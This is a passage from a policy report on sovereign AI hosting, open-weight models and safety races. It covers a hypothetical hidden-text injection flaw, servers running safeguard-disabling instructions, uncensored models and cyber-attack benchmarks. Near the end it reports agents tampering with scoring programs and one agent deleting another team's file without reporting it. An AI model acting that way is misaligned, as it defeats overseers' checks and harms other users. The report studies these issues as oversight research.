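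Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce its contractual ban on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and it couldn't directly see whether the military obeyed the ban. An Anthropic executive once asked a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's part in an operation. The court record doesn't show what the concern was, and Anthropic's chief executive later told the department that the company had no objection. The Pentagon still cited the episode as one of its reasons for calling Anthropic a risk. The judge ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, but other developers will have noticed that an awkward question can be used against them. Asking may be the only way a developer can find out about misuse in a classified system.

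The same dispute showed that a government can withdraw a model without the developer's help. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the agency that runs a shared AI platform for the civil service suspended Anthropic's models there. The military gave itself 180 days to stop. Anthropic could not have switched off its models on the classified systems itself.

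### What a national regulator gains

Moving the model to a domestic operator can also let a regulator inspect it directly for the first time. Where the law allows, inspectors can copy the logs themselves instead of requesting them from a foreign company that may not provide them.

Local staff may also recognise harms that a foreign reviewer would miss, such as a scam that imitates a regional bank. Frazier (2025) points out in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* that AI systems perform markedly worse for speakers of languages such as Arabic, Thai and Punjabi. A developer's automated filters may well have the same weakness, which would make local review more important in those languages.

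France has partly used this advantage. To earn the SecNumCloud certificate, S3NS had to meet 276 requirements set by ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. The certificate requires annual audits and a full review every three years. ANSSI looks at who the administrators are, where they work, and how the company uses subcontractors and handles incidents. S3NS can read Google's source code, which ordinary Google customers can't. French authorities therefore probably know more about this cloud than they could learn about one that Google ran from abroad.

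But these audits don't cover the models, and no regulator appears to have reported using its access to a sovereign cloud to examine a model's behaviour, obtain its prompt logs or order its withdrawal. It may be too early for such cases, since S3NS gained its certificate only in December 2025. A regulator could start with the quarantine procedure, running its own local-language safety tests on each new model before any ministry uses it.

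Inspection is much harder in an air-gapped system, where inspectors need security clearance and the customer may be a defence or intelligence agency with more influence than the regulator. Frazier expects governments that treat AI mainly as a security matter to move more of it into classified, state-controlled settings like these. Monitoring would then fall to whichever courts, parliamentary committees or internal inspectors have clearance, instead of the foreign developer, and they would need people who understand AI.

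### One flaw in three deployments

Suppose a European welfare ministry uses a closed American model to summarise benefit claims. A security researcher finds that hidden text in an uploaded document can make the model copy other claimants' details into its answer, and reports the flaw to the developer.

If the ministry uses the developer's own service over the internet, the developer can reproduce the flaw and protect every customer by putting a filter in front of the model, perhaps by Monday evening. It can then search whatever traffic it has stored for signs that anyone exploited the flaw. The ministry may be protected before it hears of the problem, but it depends on the developer to tell it whether claimants' data leaked.

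In a partner cloud, the developer has to warn the hyperscaler, which then has to warn the partner. If its contract allows, the partner could immediately block suspicious documents or switch the model off. The proper fix has to go through quarantine first, which might take days or weeks. If the partner keeps logs, it can search them for victims. Because the developer can't search those logs, it may never learn how much harm its model did there.

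With the air-gapped system, the developer may not know whom to call, because a contractor may have supplied the model. Once somebody reaches the ministry, its administrators can shut the model down in minutes. The next step depends on whether they have an approved substitute. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* notes that swapping one model for another on a classified network also takes minutes, although retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) cites sources who said, before the Pentagon's ban, that the military might wait three months or more for an equally powerful tool on its classified networks. A ministry without a substitute may be tempted to keep the faulty model running until the replacement arrives on a drive.

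Customers also need to be able to report flaws to the developer. In 2025 the CDC, the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its legitimate requests. Anthropic became aware of the problem and worked with its cloud partners and the government to fix it. If a caseworker in the welfare ministry discovers the hidden-text flaw first, reporting it to the developer can likewise lead to a fix for every customer. But if the ministry runs the model in an air-gapped system, secrecy rules may stop the caseworker from sending the document that triggers the flaw. The ministry can protect itself by switching the model off, but other users of the same model remain exposed.

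Contracts could prevent much of this. A ministry could require its supplier to keep a list of contacts for urgent warnings, store its own logs for a fixed period, and have a second model tested and ready. It could also agree in advance how its staff may describe a flaw to the developer without revealing confidential files.

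## What do open-weight models show about oversight when anyone can host them?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a large enough computer can host the model without signing a contract or telling anyone, and contracts can't bind hosts the developer doesn't know about. Open-weight models are therefore the best existing evidence about a market with very many hosts. They are also an extreme case, because many people who run them are anonymous, while a sovereign provider has a name, an address and a government.

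### How widely people use open models

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish them. By March 2026, users had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. China had overtaken the United States only in summer 2025. If Europe counts as one country, the effective number of supplier countries is about 2.2. Alibaba's Qwen alone had 942 million downloads, nearly twice as many as Meta's Llama. In February 2026, 70 percent of newly published adaptations were built on Chinese models, up from 10 percent in November 2023. State-backed projects have been slower to switch, and Llama is still their most common base.

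Download counts are only a rough measure of how much a model is used. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated software tests, and models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the total. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers may count only once. Lambert and Brand therefore also looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many hosts. Among the most-used open models there, Chinese models' share of the text processed rose from under 3 percent to more than 70 percent in 14 months.

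A lot of open-weight model use goes through companies that didn't develop the models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. That was twice what OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March. The figures come from the two companies, are months apart and leave out ChatGPT, so they don't measure independent hosts' share of all AI use. Even so, at that volume Fireworks is in a position to monitor a great deal of AI use.

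### How far open models trail the frontier

When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, its developer can restrict who uses it, but that protection lasts only until an open model gains the same ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. The gap also affects how many hosts there will be. The workshop that Stanford FSI summarised contrasted a future in which a few laboratories pull far ahead with one in which open models stay good enough for most purposes. Governments have much more reason to host their own models if open models stay good enough.

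*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have had private models with the same scores earlier, so the lag behind the true frontier is probably longer.

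Other measures give somewhat larger gaps between open and closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete. On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's separate index for hacking.

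The longest estimate comes from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results suggested two months. On an unpublished CAISI programming test, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On public mathematics tests, the two models scored almost the same. Developers can choose which results to publish, and the answers to public tests can end up in training data, so CAISI's independent estimate deserves more trust.

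| Source | Ability compared | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Average of the leaders since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | Leading open models | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the older ones. In June, the American government barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and one other model. Since 4 November, anyone has been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Mythos 5 on those tests. Even if the order had stayed in force, it would have kept that level of hacking ability from foreigners for less than five months. Tests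 on three networks can't prove that the models are equal at everything, and neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

A determined user can also narrow the gap by using more computing power on each answer. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by generating far more text per problem.

### What government testers found

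CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both abilities and safeguards. One test measured how far models got towards a working attack using 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 percent.

The British and American institutes then jointly tested its successor as the leading open model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on the Chrome test. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The institutes also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared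 with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a much harder target, but many small organisations are not well protected.

These attacks are also cheap. AISI estimates that one long attempt on the same network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

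The safeguard results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that required it to develop an attack step by step but had no obviously criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. However, none of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried could make GLM-5.2 obey instructions hidden in an email or document.

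### What outsiders can do with the weights

CAISI published its assessment 22 days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. It didn't need Z.ai's permission because it could download the model and run it on its own cloud servers. METR had to get OpenAI's approval for what it published about GPT-5.6 Sol. Any university, newspaper or foreign ministry with enough computing power can repeat CAISI's tests and dispute the results, which makes it harder for a developer to hide bad findings or exaggerate good ones. The eight-month estimate for DeepSeek is an example of this kind of oversight working.

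Scientists already depend on open models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that they made up 59 percent of the model families used in research papers that covered more than one family. Among papers that used a single family, 22 percent used Qwen. Some safety research requires the weights, because researchers need to examine what happens inside the model while it runs. AISI has a team that does this.

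Outsiders can also fix faults in open-weight models. If a model gives bad medical advice in Swahili, a Kenyan university can retrain it and publish the improved version without waiting for the developer in California or Hangzhou to fix it.

A regulator who knows how well Llama can write malicious code also knows something about the 14 state projects that adapt it. An adapted model usually keeps most of the base model's abilities and may gain more, so testing the base gives a rough minimum for what the adapted model can do. But adaptation may remove safeguards, so a good result on a safeguard test of the base doesn't guarantee that the adapted model would also do well.

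The case for open weights is weaker for problems that begin in the training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its data. Switzerland's Apertus, which did publish its data and training code, shows that a public developer can release more. Being able to test a model also doesn't give anyone the power to correct it elsewhere, since a university can publish a repaired version but can't make other hosts install it.

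### How hosts change a model

A test result describes one copy of a model with one set of settings. CAISI didn't test the model through Z.ai's own service or any commercial host, and it warns that those versions might give different results, especially for safeguards. Hosts decide how much to compress the weights, which standing instructions to give the model, and whether to filter its answers.

Even small choices about how to run a model measurably affect its scores. When CAISI left out an instruction that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10 percent. In the joint assessment, the same model scored 24 percent on the Chrome test, three points more than CAISI had reported two weeks earlier. Safeguards can differ much more, because one host may put a strict filter in front of the model while another runs a version that refuses nothing. A regulator who wants to know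 how a national chatbot behaves therefore has to test that chatbot, even if three governments have already tested its base model.

### Servers that nobody supervises

The largest count of unsupervised hosts comes from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys, a company that maps the internet. The study looked for computers running Ollama, a free program for using open models on one's own machine. By default, Ollama answers only the machine it runs on, but the owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting. Over 293 days of scanning, the study found 175,108 servers opened this way in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) puts China's share at just over 30 percent.

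Many of the servers were online only briefly. The scan found 36 percent of them only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Nearly half the servers offered models that could use tools, such as running code or contacting other software. At least 201 used standard instructions meant to turn off the model's safeguards, and the true number is probably higher because the researchers could read only some servers' instructions.

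Depending on the method, SentinelLABS couldn't tell what kind of network 16 to 19 percent of the servers were on, let alone who ran them. Yet the servers mostly ran the same few models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 ranked first, second and third by every count, and 48 percent of the servers used the same compressed format, so one flaw could affect tens of thousands of them at once. SentinelLABS calls this a "governance inversion" because responsibility is scattered among thousands of people while everyone depends on a few laboratories.

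The total is a poor estimate of how much AI runs without supervision, and it doesn't measure harm. The scan found only Ollama servers that somebody had left open, so it missed every private server, including those run by careful criminals. An open server may also be harmless, and its owner may be keeping logs. Home internet addresses often change, so some servers that appeared only once may be the same machine. The scan does show that strangers can use thousands of AI systems whose owners probably forgot to secure them.

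### Models that have lost their safeguards

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had made 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. About 89 new models appeared per month until an easier tool for removing safeguards came out in November 2025, and about 338 per month after that.

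10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended these models. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as fraud or malware, and the rest as ambiguous, since a security tester or a novelist may also want a model that doesn't refuse.

These numbers don't show how often adapted models lose their safeguards. 10a Labs searched mainly for telltale keywords, used GPT-5 to sort the results, and counted web pages rather than distinct sets of weights. It also looked only for deliberate removal, but further training can weaken a model's refusals by accident, which is the more likely problem for a tax office that adapts a model to its own forms. The office can detect this only by repeating the safety tests after training.

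Few of the modified versions so far are based on sovereign developers' models. Western models were the base for 57 percent and Chinese models for 38 percent, while models from other countries, such as South Korea and the UAE, were the base for only 1 percent. This may be because sovereign developers' models are less popular. If a sovereign developer publishes a model that people want, it should expect versions without safeguards to appear quickly.

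### Why nobody can recall a released model

People can copy model weights as easily as any other file. A copy works without an internet connection or any contact with the developer, who doesn't know how many copies exist. The developer can delete the original and ask others to delete their copies. But if 1,000 people have the model and 99 percent of them comply, ten people still have it, and any one of them can upload it again.

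Removing an original open-weight model leaves its repackaged copies in place. The models that 10a Labs found had an average of 2.4 such copies each, often under different accounts and sometimes on other sites. One account that had published 936 of the copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face. That made some models harder to find, but anyone who had already downloaded them still has them.

Taking a model out of the popular libraries still stops many casual users, though not a determined criminal group or an intelligence service. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications depended more on how easily people could install a model than on how many models existed. One model family powered 30 percent of the applications, mainly because Ollama's library offered it ready to install.

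### What overseers can still control

A developer has full control of an open-weight model only until it releases the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their joint test on 23 July. Testing the model before the weights were due was sensible, but Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and neither institute could have stopped the release. Moonshot says it cut hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing that model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks. It might have done better without the cuts, but they didn't keep it below the level that had alarmed Washington in June.

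After release, the large hosts matter most for oversight, because the strongest open models don't fit on home computers. Compressed to four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed the same way, needs 4 gigabytes and runs on a laptop. Most of the servers in the Ollama scan ran small models, and most of the copies without safeguards are small models too. Someone who wants to attack a hospital with the best open model will probably have to rent machines or use a commercial host, and either provider can keep records, filter requests and close the account. This advantage for oversight will shrink as small models improve.

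A cloud company can shut down even a forgotten server if it breaks the company's rules. By one of SentinelLABS's classifications, about a third of the forgotten servers were on the hyperscalers' clouds. The servers in people's homes are much harder to deal with.

Repositories can remove or label models, and three accounts were responsible for 52 percent of the repackaged versions. Regulators can also easily find a hospital or bank that uses an open model, and can hold it to the same standard whichever model it chose.

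For everything else, society has to be ready when the ability spreads. A delay of four to seven months is enough to fix many software flaws if defenders can use the best closed models in the meantime. Countries without that access benefit much less from the delay.

### Which lessons apply to sovereign providers

Sovereign providers are easier to identify than anonymous hosts of open-weight models. A regulator can find a national telecoms company without scanning the internet, and the company can't quietly reappear under another name. A government can require it to keep logs, install fixes and report incidents. Most sovereign providers also have no reason to remove safeguards, although police, military and intelligence users may want a model that refuses nothing.

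The lack of central repair is also a problem when sovereign providers host open models. The developer has no duty to warn a provider about a flaw and may not know the provider exists. The provider has to follow the news about its base model, then test and install each repair itself. If twenty countries host the same model, some will do this within days and others may never do so. Regulators can identify these hosts, so they could reduce the problem by recording which base model and version every public service uses.

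A state that publishes its own model can't recall it either. If someone later discovers that A.X K1, an open-weight model from South Korea, helps with something dangerous, the South Korean government can order hosts in Korea to stop running it, but not hosts abroad.

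## Do more competitors mean weaker safety standards?

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so much depends on how careful the developer is before release. More rivals can reduce that care, because being careful takes time, staff and computing power that the developer could use to get ahead. Formal models of competition mostly support this reasoning for companies close to winning a race, but few sovereign providers are that close. Some also compete mainly for their customers' trust, which can make them more careful.

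### A race in which carelessness wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. It has four rules:

1. Each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
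4. If the winner's safety is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

The losing teams' precautions don't affect whether there is a disaster, because those teams never finish. If there is a disaster, every team gets a payoff of 0. If the winner succeeds, it gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters. When µ is small, a careless team can easily beat a more skilful one.

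Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, both know this, and enmity (e) is 0.5. The stronger team's safety settles at the capability gap divided by enmity, 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. To win, the weaker team would have to cut its safety to just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of just under 0.3. If it lets the stronger team win, it gets half of 0.6, which is 0.3, so it has no reason to cut. But if the stronger team raised its safety to 0.7, the weaker team could win with a safety of nearly 0.4, which beats half of 0.7. The stronger team therefore stays at 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster.

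Adding a third team with a capability of 0.8 shrinks the gap between the top two teams to 0.1, lowers the leader's safety to 0.2, and doubles the chance of disaster to 80 percent. Adding a third team with a capability of 0.3 changes nothing, because only the runner-up can threaten the leader. Most sovereign developers resemble this weaker team.

The average risk over all possible capabilities depends on what the teams know. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth es to it. The cut also makes the team's own victory more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain equals the cost when s = µ/(en), so

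P(disaster) = 1 − µ/(en)

or zero if µ is at least en.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take bigger risks. A team with capability x chooses a safety of x/K, where K = 1 + (n − 1)e, or complete safety if x is at least K. The strongest team always wins, and averaging over its possible capabilities gives

P(disaster) = 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) if µ is below K
P(disaster) = Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) if µ is K or more

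If every team knows every capability, only the gap between the top two matters. It averages µ/(n + 1), so

P(disaster) = 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e

For a larger µ, the formula gains the term (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ), because safety can't exceed 1 however large the gap is. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same formula.

The table applies these formulas with e = 0.5.

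| What the teams know | µ | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Their own capability | 1 | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| Nothing | 4 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 4 | 4.7% | 4.0% | 34% |
| Everyone's capability | 4 | 12% | 27% | 44% |

Adding teams nearly always raises the danger. The exception in the table is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two. But each extra rival also makes a team of any given strength less careful, and with ten teams this second effect is much larger. Armstrong and colleagues write that when skill matters little, more teams "will certainly worsen the situation", but under their own formula a third team slightly lowers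 the risk if enmity is below 1/7.

Lower enmity makes every version of the race safer. Bova and colleagues studied a pledge in which every team promises to give away part of its profits if it wins, which makes losing less painful. If the teams pledge half, and each regards the donation as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31. The leader's safety in the closer three-team race then rises from 0.2 to 0.32.

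### When two rivals slow each other down

The teams in Armstrong's model choose once and can't react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change how fast they build capability at any moment, from a complete pause to a full race. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant rate slower than a firm's full speed. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and this risk never falls as that firm moves further above it.

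Suppose the profits of two evenly matched firms grow by 10 percent a year when both race, and the safety threshold rises at 40 percent of full speed. If both keep pace with the threshold, their profits grow by 4 percent a year and they run no risk. Racing adds 6 percentage points of growth, so both firms do better by pacing themselves if racing carries an effective disaster risk of more than 6 percent a year. Each firm is also tempted to pull ahead alone, so the risk may have to be higher for pacing to last.

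Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when risk is low and pace themselves when it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Pacing is more likely when safety research progresses faster and firms are more patient. But racing remains possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

When the firms pace themselves, the leader eventually pauses until its rival or the threshold catches up, while the follower keeps racing. The follower's racing adds no risk, because the risk depends only on the more capable firm. A national laboratory that is years behind could likewise work as fast as it liked until it got close to the frontier.

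The two models have different implications for sharing information about capabilities. In Armstrong's model, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, so publishing capability tests could reduce safety by showing each company how close its rivals are. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm can build up a lead in secret before its rival can respond. Their assumption that firms can respond to each other fits the frontier companies better, since those companies release new models every few months and watch each other closely. Their result supports placing evaluators inside the companies, but it was derived for two firms and may not hold for ten.

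### Adding laboratories at the frontier

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though the expected harm from reaching AGI exceeds the expected benefit. Dziuda told the public policy school UChicago Harris (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

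That critical number also determines whether subsidies lower or raise the risk. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, they can spend some of the extra resources on safety and the risk falls, but when there are more, the risk rises. Government funding for computing power could therefore have either effect.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) uses illustrative numbers to study the race between AI laboratories. It covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Reaching the second AI early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the business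 of all of them.

A laboratory will accept a month's delay only if this removes enough danger. Gan calls the required amount the hurdle:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later), κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term grows with N because each laboratory counts only its own share of the losses it might cause. The second grows because each laboratory has more rivals to take the prize from. With three laboratories, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. A common rule setting one pace for everyone would have a hurdle of only 0.25 percent, because it would include everyone's losses and nobody could win the prize by speeding up.

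| Laboratories | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures follow from a scenario, and Gan doesn't offer them as forecasts. The 75 percent starting risk comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three laboratories would use half their computing power for research. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

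The first four columns of figures also assume that a new laboratory adds danger only by making the others hurry. If each laboratory also adds danger of its own, Gan's formula gives hurdles of 7.5 percent for two laboratories, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Each of five laboratories is then no more reckless than each of two, but the total risk is higher because something can go wrong in more places.

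When there are more laboratories, one that slows down is also less likely to get the others to do the same. For a prize worth three times a laboratory's other business, if one of two laboratories slows down a little, the other does too. With three laboratories, the others don't react to a small slowdown, and with four they speed up. Even if one of three laboratories slows to the pace a common rule would set, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 57 percent.

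Minimum standards for safety work help much less if laboratories keep racing. In Gan's model, three racing laboratories required to use 25 percent of their computing power for safety instead of 5 would put all the rest into capability research and serve no customers. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety work and a common pace, it would be 4 percent.

Gan finds one other way to slow the race. If every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the same pace. Open-weight releases don't work like this today, because they come months late and leave out much of the research behind them.

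### When customers punish mistakes

Most harm from AI is less than catastrophic and falls on a particular company's customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one developer supplies a model to several competing firms, and covers ordinary errors such as toxic answers or unqualified advice. In one example, a group of travel agencies use a chatbot, and an agency loses reputation and perhaps pays a penalty if the chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about a cancellation.

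The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then bargains with the developer over the fee, adds its own safety training, and decides how much to sell. More safety data lowers the cost of accidents, but with diminishing returns. For example, if the cost is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, a firm has to quadruple its data to halve the cost.

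Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so it gains more from improving safety than the industry as a whole does. The developer may spend too little because its fee captures only part of the benefit its safety work brings to the firms and their customers. A legal minimum for safety raises spending, but a strict one cuts profits and could drive the developer out of the market.

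This describes many sovereign providers better than a race does, since they adapt a base model and serve local customers. But developers such as Meta and Alibaba give their open-weight models away, so they don't collect the fee that rewards safety work in Tsoy's model. These developers may still care about their reputation, but the extra safety work falls mainly on the providers.

The result also depends on whether customers can notice mistakes and switch providers. A bank that chooses among three national hosts can do both, but a person who applies for benefits through a ministry's only chatbot can't switch and may never learn that its answer was wrong.

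### What sovereign providers compete for

Race models assume that whoever finishes first wins an enormous prize. According to a critique of this assumption in Lawfare, AI competition has no finish line, rivals quickly copy new knowledge, and few AI products benefit from the network effects that would keep the first company dominant. If that is right, frontier companies lose less by coming second than the models assume, and so have less reason to cut corners on safety.

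Most sovereign developers are unlikely to build the most advanced AI first, even if they rush. Releasing SEA-LION hastily, for example, would not help Singapore overtake Anthropic. More developers can still increase the danger without any rivalry, because each decides separately what to release, and a larger group is more likely to include one that underestimates the risk. This problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, arises only if their models have abilities that others lack.

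Sovereign projects can affect the frontier race indirectly by buying chips. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, every new firm joins the race, but a national cluster that translates court documents stays out of it and uses chips the leaders could have bought, which should slow them a little. Sovereign AI makes up enough of Nvidia's sales that the effect might not be trivial. But some of that money pays for clusters like the one in the United Arab Emirates that will run OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's growing business there helps fund its own frontier work.

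A publicly funded developer doesn't have to maximise profit, so it can move more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted society's losses. A government has reason to count at least its own citizens' losses. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances, and UChicago Harris explains that it might encourage private competitors to be more careful. UChicago Harris names Switzerland as a country advancing a similar approach. However, Switzerland's Apertus is well below the frontier, so the leading companies have little reason to respond to it. A public project would probably have to be much closer to the frontier to change their behaviour.

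Governments can also be impatient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that countries may have to choose between building up domestic AI and taking safety measures that slow it down, particularly if they think other countries aren't taking them. Publicly funded developers still face this pressure if a minister has promised a model that rivals ChatGPT before the next election. South Korea's five teams are also competing with each other for state support. If officials judge them mainly by benchmark scores, the teams have good reason to neglect safety tests that don't affect those scores.

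In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They could catch up by taking risks, a temptation that a national developer faces if it has orders to reach the frontier but not if it has accepted a modest role. Choices in a game are also weak evidence of how a laboratory with lawyers, engineers and a reputation to protect would behave.

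### Do larger developers behave better?

The models of competition predict what developers have an incentive to do. Tests of their AI systems give some evidence of what they have done, but a system can also behave badly because nobody knows how to train it better.

In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

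| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

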